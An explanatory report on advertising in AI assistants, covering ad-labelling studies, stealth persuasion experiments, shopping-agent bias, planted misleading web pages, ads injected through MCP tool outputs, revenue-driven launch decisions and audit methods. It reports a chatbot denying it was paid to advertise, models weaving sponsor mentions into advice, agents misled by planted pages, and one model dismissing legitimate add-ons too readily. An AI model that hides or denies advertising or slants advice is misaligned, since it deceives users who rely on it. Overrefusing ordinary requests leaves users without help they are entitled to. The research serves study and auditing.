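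About half of the 58 people in the groups with the link didn't notice it, and only four clicked it. Searchers missed ads about as often in the survey the FTC cited in 2013. Between 67% and 88% of the people who saw ads noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands, but fewer realized that the mentions were advertising. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy.

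People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabeled ads than when they contained no ads. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may not be reliable. But it suggests a problem for companies that judge their assistants by user approval, because a version with unlabeled ads might score as well as one without ads, or even better.

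The ads did do some harm. In one case, the chatbot was helping a teacher write a cover letter and inserted a sentence about using the design tool Canva. An AI judge rated the ad-carrying model's conversation lower in every category, although the model's scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Once people learned about the ads, many called them manipulative. About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the ads or asked it to stop, far more than used the link. One participant said the chatbot had answered no when asked whether it was being paid to advertise.

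Tang and colleagues put an ad into every reply where one was even slightly relevant, almost eight per conversation. A real company would probably show fewer, and people might find those even harder to spot.

Where the ad appears also matters. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early or late in it, or after it. They collected 18,576 judgments from people comparing two placements at a time and converted them into four scores that add up to 1, so a placement that people neither favored nor disfavored would score about 0.25.

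| | Before | Late in the answer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, labeled ad | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Overall preference, unlabeled ad | 0.132 | 0.352 | 0.281 |

People liked a labeled ad best after the answer, where ChatGPT shows its ads, and said they would be most likely to click on it there. In this case, the interests of users and advertisers coincide. Without a label, people preferred the ad late in the answer, where it reads as part of the advice, but said they would be more likely to click on it at the end. Removing the label therefore makes an ad inside the answer more acceptable to readers, presumably because it no longer looks like an interruption.

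Ai and colleagues never showed an answer without an ad, so their scores don't measure how much people would mind having one. They also tested whether AI models could replace the human judges, as a company might want when tuning thousands of layouts. Choosing among three possible verdicts, eight leading models matched people's verdicts at best about half the time. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the models' verdicts were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average. A company that relied on such judges would optimize its ads for a poor proxy of what people want.

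### Hidden and open persuasion

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored eBooks got many more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. But when offered the choice of keeping the book or taking a dollar, the people persuaded by the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it. The chatbot may have found them books they liked, or the dollar offer may be a crude way to measure regret.

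A much longer experiment suggests that subtle influence is weaker than many people fear. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a full-featured assistant and had 3,160 US voters use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

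The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change is too small to distinguish from no effect.

One reason is that people rarely gave the assistant an opening. After five weeks only a third of the group had met the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page, and still 40% never encountered it. But low exposure explains only part of the result. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did encounter it, the average effect on them was

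0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

standard deviations, which is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant mentioned the policy only in passing, and a passing mention seems to do little.

An advertiser has one advantage over a political campaigner, since people who want a mattress ask about mattresses. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant and, for half of them, told it to present social media favorably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If shopping works similarly, a company would gain little by slipping products into unrelated conversations and more by slanting answers to questions people already ask. A preference between two mattresses is probably also easier to change than an opinion on government policy, though this experiment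 didn't test that.

### Whom a shopping agent works for

An agent that shops for its user makes the choice itself, so it can favor a company without persuading anyone. Such agents favor some companies even when nobody has paid for it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models and found that most favored offers from Booking.com and many avoided Expedia, even when the offers met the user's requirements equally well. An agent's repeated choice of one company is therefore not in itself evidence that the company paid.

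Training can produce such a preference by accident. When the better offer in the training examples came from one source more often, the agents learned to use the source as a shortcut and favored it afterwards. Balancing the examples reduced the preference. A set of examples that favored a company's commercial partner in this way would have the same effect as a deliberate bias and would be much harder to find than a line in a prompt.

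A "Sponsored" label can also make an AI agent less likely to pick a product, according to Pouryousef and colleagues' account of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). A person who wants neutral advice might welcome that. But Pouryousef and colleagues also report that *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, 2026) found the label counts against an item less when the agent's instructions describe it as working for a booking platform. An operator could therefore make an agent more likely to pick sponsored items by describing its job in the prompt, without naming a sponsor. An auditor looking for sponsors' names would miss this.

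In *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026), the same two researchers, Wadi and Ma, found that agents look through more listings than people do, and that a low position hurts a listing less with agents than with people. Agents are most likely to skip listings in the middle, but do so less when they reason for longer. Wadi and Ma conclude that what a listing displays may matter more to an agent than where it appears. If so, advertisers will benefit less from the top position that search engines have sold since the 1990s and more from the wording of a page.

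### Pages written for assistants to recommend

Site owners have begun to adapt to AI assistants, much as they adapted to web search with SEO. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web content so that AI assistants find it, cite it and recommend what it promotes. Like SEO, it can be honest, such as stating clearly what a product does, or deceptive. Deceptive GEO leaves an assistant's users worse off than people looking at a results page, because they see one finished recommendation and may never look at the pages behind it.

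In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recommend products and services promoted by misleading pages. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted pages promoting a particular product or service among otherwise real search results. On average, the models recommended the promoted product or service 13.4% of the time.

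| Model | Recommended the planted product |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% |

The experiment assumes that the planted pages already appear in the search results, though getting them there is often the hard part. The rates therefore don't measure how often real assistants give people bad recommendations. They do show that the choice of model makes a very large difference once a misleading page appears in the results.

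Chen and colleagues tested more than one model in four model families, and in all four the smaller or faster versions were easier to mislead. They warn that "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers" if companies give cheaper models to people who pay less without explaining the difference. This matters for assistants funded by ads because most of their users don't pay. A company could prevent its own advertisers from influencing its answers and still leave free users more exposed to marketing from everyone else.

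In about 6% of the cases where the model didn't recommend the planted product, its answer still moved noticeably toward recommending it, compared with the answer it gave without the planted pages. Part of that is probably random variation, because models don't give exactly the same answer twice, but counting only outright recommendations may miss some of the planted pages' effect.

An instruction to check sources against each other and watch for manipulation lowered the rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. But too much suspicion can also make a model less useful. When Chen and colleagues asked for add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the program or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, even with no planted pages. GPT-5.4 mini, which had an excellent score on ordinary products, gave useful answers to the same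 questions, but once the researchers planted pages about invented add-ons, it recommended installing them in all ten cases.

### Ads served to agents through tools

Besides reading web pages, agents call tools that other companies run, such as a hotel search or a price comparison. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a model send a request to an outside service and get text back. A tool's operator can put an ad in that text. The ad reaches the model first, and the user sees it only if the model includes it in its reply.

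This market is still very small. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP services and found evidence of ads on 579 (0.57%). Among 122,656 tools that users install on their own computers, 52 contained ads. These are minimum figures because the researchers couldn't look behind logins. Counting services also doesn't measure how many people use each one. But the researchers confirmed 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and chat apps, which shows that advertisers are interested.

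The ads they found were poorly labeled:

- 9.3% had an explicit label saying that they were sponsored.
- 42.2% gave no sign of being ads under any of five criteria, which included naming the advertiser and stating the commercial relationship.
- 64.9% of their links hid where they led.

Queries that mentioned buying something also returned quite different ads from general queries on the same subject, but each tool labeled its ads the same way for both. In more than half of the cases, the tool's own operator had inserted the ad, usually as an affiliate link. A rule that applied only to the large advertising networks would not cover these ads.

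The separation that OpenAI describes doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the ads that OpenAI sells. An ad in a tool's response arrives in the same text as the prices and opening hours the model needs for its answer. Even if the tool labels the ad, the model may leave the label out of its answer, as the models in Wu and colleagues' tests often did with sponsorship information they had been given.

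Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid item in a tool's response carry a standard tag with the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad and the real destination of the link. The app could then show this information to the user regardless of what the model wrote. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on operators to tag their own ads. If a tag makes agents less likely to choose an item, an operator who earns a commission has a reason to leave the tag off.

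## How revenue could change what an assistant is optimized for

In the experiments on sponsored flights and planted web pages, the commercial pressure came from text the model could read. Revenue can also shape an assistant without the model reading anything about sponsors, because the company decides which pages the assistant retrieves, how much computing power each user gets, which versions to release and whose feedback to train on. The table lists six ways revenue can shape an assistant, starting with the most direct.

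| Route | Closest precedent in search | Evidence for assistants | Does separating ads from answers block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor instructions in the system prompt | GoTo's sale of places in its ranking | Experiments, but no known case at a large assistant | Yes |
| Retrieval and product feeds | Google's preference for its own services | One partial case, Instant Checkout | Only if it also covers the retrieval system |
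| Follow-up suggestions and answer length | Search suggestions in Chrome in 2019 | Perplexity's sponsored questions, since dropped | No |
| Computing for free users | Weak: the 2020 test of worse results | Plans differ, but they did before ads | No |
| Launch decisions | Revenue in Bing's launch criterion | Launches based on approval, not on ad revenue | No |
| Feedback from users who see ads | Rankings that learn from clicks on pages with ads | None published | No |

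### Instructions, retrieval and tools

The simplest way to favor a sponsor is to add a line to the system prompt. Maier and colleagues attribute the power of even a mild hint there to models ranking the system prompt above the user's instructions. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), an academic proposal for selling ads inside answers, includes such a prompt, with instructions to answer in exactly three sentences, mention the winning advertiser once, and connect the ad to the answer "very naturally" instead of adding it at the end. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) also puts ads inside answers but would require platforms to mark where they are.

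Companies have been more cautious than researchers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the main assistants' official documentation in May 2026 and found no public auction for places inside the generated text. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers works well against selling such places, because the model has no information about whether an ad is present, according to Asad Awan of OpenAI on the OpenAI Podcast.

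Retrieval is less obvious. An assistant that looks things up writes its answer from whatever documents its search returns. Qiu and Mei express the chance that it recommends a product *x* as a sum over the sets of documents *D* that the search might return:

*P*(recommend *x*) = Σ *P*(recommend *x* | *D*) × *P*(retrieve *D*)

A payment has to change only the second factor. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain mattress 60% of the time when a favorable review of it is among the retrieved pages, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the search returns the review for 30% of questions, the assistant recommends the mattress in

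0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 25%

of its answers. If the company adds a bonus to the review's score, so that the search returns it 70% of the time, the rate rises to

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 45%

The model and its instructions haven't changed, and the answer contains nothing that anyone could label as an ad.

Brin and Page described this kind of small bonus in 1998, and the European Commission found in 2026 that Google ranked its own services above competitors'. The closest documented case for an assistant is Instant Checkout. ChatGPT ranked merchants partly by whether they offered the feature, which also earned OpenAI a fee. Perplexity, by contrast, says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers prevents such a bonus as long as no revenue signal enters the index or the feeds used to produce the answer. Outsiders would need the ranking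 scores to check that.

The same choice has larger consequences when an agent makes it. A hotel site that Google ranks too low still appears in the results. But if an agent calls one booking service and not another, the user never sees the second service's hotels, which Qiu and Mei call total foreclosure.

### More answers, more places for ads

ChatGPT shows most of its ads below answers, so a conversation with more answers has more room for them. Suppose 20% of answers carry an ad and each ad earns two cents. A question ChatGPT settles in one answer brings in 0.4 cents on average. If that answer ends with an offer to compare prices, and the user accepts it and a later one, the conversation has three answers and brings in an average of 1.2 cents. It would probably earn more, because questions about prices attract ads more easily.

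Whether the company gains from the longer conversation depends on what each answer costs. If each answer costs 0.3 cents, the longer conversation triples the profit from 0.1 to 0.3 cents, but if each costs 0.5 cents, it triples the loss. Computing costs therefore give the company a reason not to bother users with pointless follow-up questions, but that reason weakens as costs fall.

Ad revenue could also affect answer length. A long answer pushes the ad below it off the screen, so a company that tracked ad revenue might prefer several short answers to one complete one. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI does this, and the company has found places for ads that don't depend on the answers, such as the wait while an image is generated.

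The closest precedent in search is the plan to win back lost searches by showing more suggestions in Chrome's address bar. Any one of these suggestions is hard to object to. Qiu and Mei point out that an accurate, balanced answer can still steer the user toward actions that earn money for someone. "Check reviews before buying" is sensible advice, but it could also promote a review site.

Separating ads from answers doesn't prevent a model from learning to prolong conversations, because it can learn this without knowing that ads exist. A promise about what the model is optimized for would help more. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises not to optimize for time spent. That covers part of the problem, but ad revenue depends more on the number of messages than on minutes.

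### Computing for free users

Even when advertisers have no influence on an answer, it can come from a smaller model or from less reasoning time. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI listed different context windows for its plans. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Free users had 16,000 tokens, Go and Plus subscribers 32,000, and Pro subscribers 128,000.

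Ads didn't cause these differences, since Willison found the same limits on a pricing page from September 2025. Go also had the same window as Plus, though only Go was about to get ads. But OpenAI has since tied ads to how much computing free users get, by letting them turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

Search offers little guidance on how ads would affect the computing an assistant spends on each user, because a results page is cheap to produce and everyone gets roughly the same one. The most relevant evidence is Google's 2020 test, in which a considerable drop in quality reduced revenue only slightly. OpenAI says that ads pay for better free service, which is plausible because a company can justify spending more on computing for users who bring in money.

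### Launch decisions and small losses

A company that weighs revenue when it decides what to release is following some version of this rule:

ship if Δproxy + *λ* · Δrevenue > 0

Δproxy is the change in the company's measure of user benefit, and Δrevenue is the change in revenue, both in percent. *λ* is how much measured benefit the company will give up for an extra 1% of revenue. If *λ* is 0.1, the company will accept a change that lowers measured benefit by 1% only if it raises revenue by more than 10%. If *λ* is 0.5, revenue must rise by more than 2%. If *λ* is zero, no increase in revenue is enough.

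A company can apply *λ* without writing it down. Managers do this when they look at both numbers and approve a lucrative change despite a small loss for users, and they can raise *λ* in a bad quarter without announcing it. Bing openly includes revenue in its launch criterion. At Google in 2019, the head of the Chrome team wrote that the team would probably have held back a useful change that reduced searches until other changes could make up for the loss.

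The best-documented launch for assistants is the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, but the fault there was in the proxy, which measured users' approval instead of their benefit. There is no public evidence that OpenAI counts ad revenue when it chooses between models. Awan said on the podcast that user trust comes first, then user value, then advertiser value, and revenue last. Taken literally, that ranking sets *λ* to zero and lets revenue decide only ties, but a loss too small to measure would look like a tie.

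Suppose a change lowers the true benefit to users by 0.2% and raises revenue. The company's test has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, so it detects most losses of 0.5% but not most losses of 0.2%. If the company ignores revenue, it launches the harmful change only when chance makes the measured effect positive, about 13% of the time. If it treats the extra revenue as worth 0.3 points of user benefit, it launches the change whenever the measured loss is smaller than 0.3 points, about 71% of the time.

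Small losses add up. Take a company whose tests detect only losses of 0.5% or more, and suppose it makes 50 launches that each lower true quality by 0.2%:

0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905

Quality is now 9.5% lower, although no test showed a loss. At the rate Google launched search changes in 2023, 50 launches take about four days.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that every launch does harm. If losses and gains were equally common, they would roughly cancel out. But if revenue biases which launches are selected, as in the calculation with *λ*, that would be enough to cause the same decline more slowly.

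Progress in AI would also hide it. If a better model raises quality by 20% over the same period, the result is

1.20 × 0.905 ≈ 1.086

Users would have an assistant that was 8.6% better than before and no reason to suspect that they had lost half of the improvement. This route most resembles what happened in search, and separating ads from answers doesn't block it, because companies make launch decisions outside the answer system.

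### Feedback from users who have seen ads

The least direct route runs through training data. When people rate an answer with an ad below it, they may partly be rating the ad. Suppose 60% of users approve of an answer when a useful ad follows it, and 50% when the ad is irrelevant or missing. Answers that name products get a useful ad 80% of the time, and other answers 30% of the time. Even if the answers are equally good, the approval rates differ:

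names products: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 58%

doesn't: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 53%

A reward model trained on these ratings will score answers that name products higher, and the assistant will learn to write such answers, although neither model was shown an ad. If ads annoyed people instead, the assistant would learn to avoid naming products, even when the user needed one.

Ai and colleagues provide some evidence that ads affect people's judgments, since people preferred an ad in a different position when its label was removed. If a company trained its model on such judgments, how clearly it labeled its ads would therefore affect what the model learned.

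The people who give feedback may also become less typical, because those who mind ads most can pay or opt out.

Google's ranking has a similar weakness, since it learns partly from clicks on pages where ads draw some of the clicks away. How much this distorts the ranking isn't public. Ads could also distort an assistant if it were trained on feedback from conversations that contained them. OpenAI doesn't say in its two statements of ad principles whether it trains on such feedback. The company could fairly easily prevent the problem by leaving those conversations out of training, since it knows which ones had ads.

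The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to bring in ad revenue. Feedback could train a model to do this even if no one chose revenue as a goal.

### A model of ads and subscriptions

Whether ads would give free users a better or worse assistant depends on all the plans a company sells, because a good free plan competes with the paid ones. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) work out what a profit-maximizing company with no competitors would offer.

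Each plan in their model has a quality *q*, an ad intensity *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Users differ only in how much they value quality. This valuation, *θ*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the company can't observe it, so it has to let people choose their own plan. A user's benefit is

*θq*(1 − *δα*) − *T*

where *δ* is the share of quality that ads destroy at full intensity. Ads might do this by slanting recommendations, by making users trust good answers less, or by making them hold back information. In a survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% of 1,000 US users of AI assistants said they would become less willing to use personalization once there were ads.

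Supplying quality costs *q*²/2 per user, and ads earn

*mqα* + *r*(*α* − *α*²/2)

Here *m* is the extra ad revenue from better service, and *r* is what ads earn regardless of quality. Better service could raise ad revenue because an assistant that understands its user better can also match ads better. The evidence for *m* is indirect. Google and Microsoft use the content of conversations to match ads, but that doesn't prove that better answers earn more.

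Without ads, a company that improves its cheap plan has to pay for the computing and also cut the price of its best plan to keep subscribers from switching to the cheap one. In the model, the company therefore offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. Ads make it profitable to serve some of them.

The next table compares four users under subscriptions alone and under the best mix of ads and subscriptions for the company. The figures come from the model's formulas with *δ* = 0.6, *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15, one of the cases that Ji and colleagues plot. Quality here means the quality that remains after the damage from ads.

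| Valuation *θ* | Ad intensity in the mix | Quality, subscriptions only | Quality, with ads | Price, subscriptions only | Price, with ads | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | Better off |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Better off |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.14 | Worse off |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Worse off |

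The user at 0.40 gets a useful assistant for the first time. The company supplies the user at 0.60 with more capability than before (0.28 instead of 0.20), but ads remove 60% of it, leaving a noticeably worse assistant. This user still gains on balance because they pay less than half as much. The user at 0.75 is supplied with less capability than before, and ads remove part of that too.

The most surprising result is that users on the top plan, who see no ads and get exactly the same service, pay about 7% more, because the lower plans have become less attractive and users have less to gain by switching to them. Ji and colleagues prove that, within the range of cases they study, everyone on a partly ad-funded or ad-free plan is worse off than under subscriptions alone, while some users with full ads are better off.

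Ads can pay for more capability in the lowest-tier plans, as OpenAI says, but more capability doesn't always mean better help. In the model, ads also damage the service for the half of users who value quality least, and this helps the company because it keeps premium subscribers from switching to the plan with ads. A company that sold only ads wouldn't have that reason to tolerate the damage.

Limits on advertising can help users, but a ban isn't always best. In one example, the total benefit to users is 0.032 without a limit, 0.042 with a ban, and 0.049 when the law caps ads at 78% of full intensity. But if some users still have no useful service, slightly tightening a loose cap makes users worse off overall, because it removes money that pays for service for users at the bottom. The best case is when computing gets cheaper. The company then raises quality and shows some users fewer ads,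 and it may still earn more from advertising because each remaining ad is worth more. In one calculation, halving the cost of computing raised ad revenue by about 3.6%.

OpenAI's plans somewhat resemble this menu, with ads on Free and Go and none on Plus and Pro, but as Ji and colleagues point out, the resemblance doesn't confirm their predictions. The model also assumes that users know the quality of each plan when they choose, and that the company sticks to what it offered. Objective drift is a problem precisely when users can't see the change. The model describes what a company would want to sell to well-informed customers, and it probably understates what the company could do without users noticing.

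### How far the comparison with search holds

Most of these routes depend on conditions that search and assistants share. Users pay nothing, advertisers pay to reach people who are about to buy something, and companies use proxy metrics to guide decisions and keep their launch data private. But assistants also differ from search in some ways that make drift more likely and others that make it less likely.

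Assistants give one answer instead of a list. A search user who distrusts the first result can look at the second, and several sites compete for the click. An assistant does the comparing for the user, so a slanted recommendation is more influential and harder to notice. The single answer also leaves the company with no one else to blame when the recommendation is bad. People who buy a bad mattress after asking ChatGPT will be angry with ChatGPT, whereas after a search they may be angry with the review site.

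Subscriptions give assistants an advantage over search engines. OpenAI describes advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for companies and fees from developers. Missing an advertising target would hurt it less than it would have hurt Google in 2019, and it needs a product that people will pay for. In Ji and colleagues' model, however, subscriptions also give a company the reason to keep its cheaper plans worse. Having two sources of income reduces the pressure on each, but it doesn't make the company's interests the same as its users'.

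Running the most advanced models is also "brutally expensive", according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A search company can do well without ads on most of its pages, as long as the commercial ones earn enough. A free answer without an ad loses more money than a search page without one, so an assistant company has a stronger reason to look for revenue and to save on computing. The cost also discourages it from dragging out conversations, whereas search companies never had to worry much about the cost of extra use.

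Finally, assistants remember their users. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT chooses ads based on earlier chats as well as the current one. Search engines personalize too, but people tell an assistant far more, and in their own words. University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to wind down after a stressful day and gets an ad for alcohol delivery. The assistant's memory might include that this person has been trying to drink less. The assistant could use that information to leave out the ad, but a system tuned for clicks could learn that people trying to drink less click on alcohol ads, and show it.

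Memory can also prolong an advertiser's influence. Qiu and Mei warn that a commercial association stored in an agent's memory affects every later conversation and never expires, whereas a search ad disappears when the user moves to the next page.

The comparison with search is most reliable for launch decisions, ad load and labels, because those depend on how a company measures its product and hardly at all on whether the product is a list or an answer. It is less reliable for retrieval, tools and memory, where an assistant company can influence its users in ways that search companies couldn't. It is least reliable for cost, since no search company ever had to limit the quality of its results according to what each user paid.

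### Whether competition protects users

The most common reason for optimism is that users can easily switch assistants. Google handled about 89% of US searches and paid to be the default on most phones, while ChatGPT faces several capable competitors. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, and Google had kept them out of the Gemini app when OpenAI announced its ad test. Competition has restrained OpenAI before. The company postponed its work on advertising in December 2025 to focus on improving ChatGPT, and it brought back GPT-4o after users complained.

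But those users were reacting to something they could notice. Competition rewards qualities that people can judge, and they can't easily judge whether an assistant recommended the best mattress or just a decent one. To compare assistants that way, they would already have to know which mattress was better, and then they wouldn't need to ask. The flattering version of GPT-4o won its A/B test because people liked it, so a company that refused to release it would have looked worse to users than one that did.

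Competition can even make things worse, because a company that is losing money and fears its rivals has more reason to raise *λ* than a monopoly with money to spare. Memory also makes it harder for users to leave, because a new assistant lacks the information the old one had learned. Ji and colleagues checked how competition would change their results and found that prices for partly ad-funded and ad-free plans still moved in opposite directions. The check doesn't settle the matter, because it couldn't determine what prices competitors would set.

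Competition should protect people well against cluttered pages, slow answers and code that doesn't run. It will do little about small biases in advice unless someone measures them and publishes the results, so people know which assistants to avoid.

### A conflict of interest without harm

A trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she profits from has breached her duty even if the investment does well. Lange uses this example to argue that asking whether ads have harmed anyone comes too late. Fiduciary law, which governs trustees and others who manage someone else's interests, protects people from conflicted judgment whether or not it harms them, because they can't check the trustee's reasons.

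Lange holds that a developer comes under such a duty only if it controls an assistant that users rely on and has undertaken to act for them. It can give that undertaking without a contract, by designing a product that presents itself as being on the user's side. A general assistant qualifies if someone has used it for months, given it instructions and trusted it with personal information.

Lange sorts developers' measurements into three kinds. Signals that track what benefits users create no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a matter of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the scores are misleading and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue are a conflict from the start. Any *λ* above zero in the launch rule is therefore a conflict, even if every launch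 so far has been good for users.

The standard remedy for a conflict of interest is to eliminate it. If that isn't possible, the developer has to neutralize it, so that it doesn't affect decisions, and if that fails, stop the activity. OpenAI's separate ad system neutralizes the conflict while ChatGPT is writing an answer. Lange's proposals also cover training and launches. He wants different teams to be responsible for engagement and for how the assistant treats users, with independent reviews, recorded reasons for each decision, and people accountable for those decisions. He doubts that this will be easy. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but an assistant's engagement measure is often close to what the developer trains the model to maximize.

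The argument is strict, and Lange softens it by allowing developers to consider profit as long as they don't sacrifice users' interests for it. That is reasonable, but it brings back the question of what users lost, which the argument was supposed to avoid. Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries also object that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty on such a scale, and that the label could replace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to long-term relationships and offering it as a complement to regulation.

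Some legal theorists regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, the ones both sides would have agreed to if they had discussed them. On that view, people who accept ads in exchange for a free assistant may have given up some of their protection. But they can only agree to what they know about, and although they can see the ads, they cannot see how much weight the company gives to revenue when it chooses the next model.

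In *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, former OpenAI researcher Hitzig suggests putting users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative outside the company, with a legal duty to act for users. Her example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative where members store their health data and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. A similar body for assistants could keep a company from using old conversations to choose ads, but the company would still decide how to train its models and which ones to release.

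## Measuring drift from outside

Outsiders can't see how much weight a company gives to revenue, but they can ask its assistant for advice and check the advice. They can detect a change only if they started asking before it happened. Bevendorff and colleagues tracked product-review searches for a year, but they began too late to show a long decline.

### A panel of questions with known answers

An audit starts with a panel, a fixed list of questions and the best answer to each. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, took 2,528 real requests for buying advice from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Such requests are shorter and vaguer than the ones researchers make up. But the people who typed them were unusually interested in technology, so a panel for the general public would need more questions about things like mattresses and insurance.

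The best answers are harder to obtain because products and prices change. One solution is to put all the necessary information in the question, such as three phone plans and the amount of data the user needs. The right answer then never changes, so auditors can compare scores from 2026 and 2030. But the assistant can answer such a question without searching the web, and a company could favor its advertisers in the search. The panel therefore also needs open questions, such as which budget monitor to buy. Before each round, independent product testers would list the acceptable answers without seeing what any assistant recommends. The best answer to a third group of questions should involve buying nothing.

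Auditors should publish some of their questions so that others can repeat the test, and keep the rest secret so that a company can't tune its assistant to the full set.

It is too late to collect a new baseline in the United States. OpenAI began testing ads there on February 9, but *ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight* (Garg, 2026) reports that the share of tracked answers with an ad stayed near zero until May 26, when it jumped to 14.12% overall and 47.7% in the US. An audit that counted all answers after February 9 as coming from the period with ads would have included more than three months with almost none. Companies that track ChatGPT's answers for marketers, as Garg's does, may have kept answers from before May 26, and those archives could be the best US baseline left. Researchers can still collect a new baseline in countries without ads.

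### Asking through the consumer product

Most tests of language models use the API, an interface that lets a developer's software send questions directly to the model. The API is cheap and convenient, but it carries no ads, and ordinary users don't see its answers.

A chatbot and its API often give different answers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and for ChatGPT the difference was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts didn't reliably close the gap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to ChatGPT's website and, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to its API. On average, 12.0% of the websites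 cited in either answer appeared in both. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the chat version of GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often as the API version.

An auditor could copy most of Wang and colleagues' procedure. They opened a new chat in a fresh browser for every question, turned off memory, used accounts on the same plan and network, and submitted each question to all versions within seconds. They have released their software for monitoring chatbots. But an audit of advertising has to leave web search on, which Wang and colleagues turned off where they could. It also has to use accounts that show ads, and theirs were ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which have none. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't log in, and OpenAI's original test showed ads only to logged-in users. Neither study could therefore show whether the advice given to users on ad-funded plans has changed.

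Repeating each question matters as much as choosing the interface. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only 17.8% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser is almost worthless as evidence. Auditors have to ask each question many times, in random order, and repeat the whole round every few weeks.

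### Which accounts, countries and questions to compare

The cleanest comparison is between free accounts with ads and free accounts that have turned ads off in exchange for fewer messages. Auditors can assign new accounts to the two groups at random. They can also compare Go, which has ads, with Plus, which doesn't. Other differences between those plans could affect the answers, so a change over time in how far the answers differ is better evidence of drift than a difference measured once.

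None of these comparisons would detect a change in a model that every plan uses. If revenue affects how OpenAI trains that model, paying subscribers get the changed answers too, and the gap stays at zero. To detect this, auditors need the scores against known best answers and an assistant without ads for comparison, such as Claude. If ChatGPT fell behind Claude on shopping questions but not on others, that would be suspicious, though it could also mean that Anthropic had improved its shopping advice.

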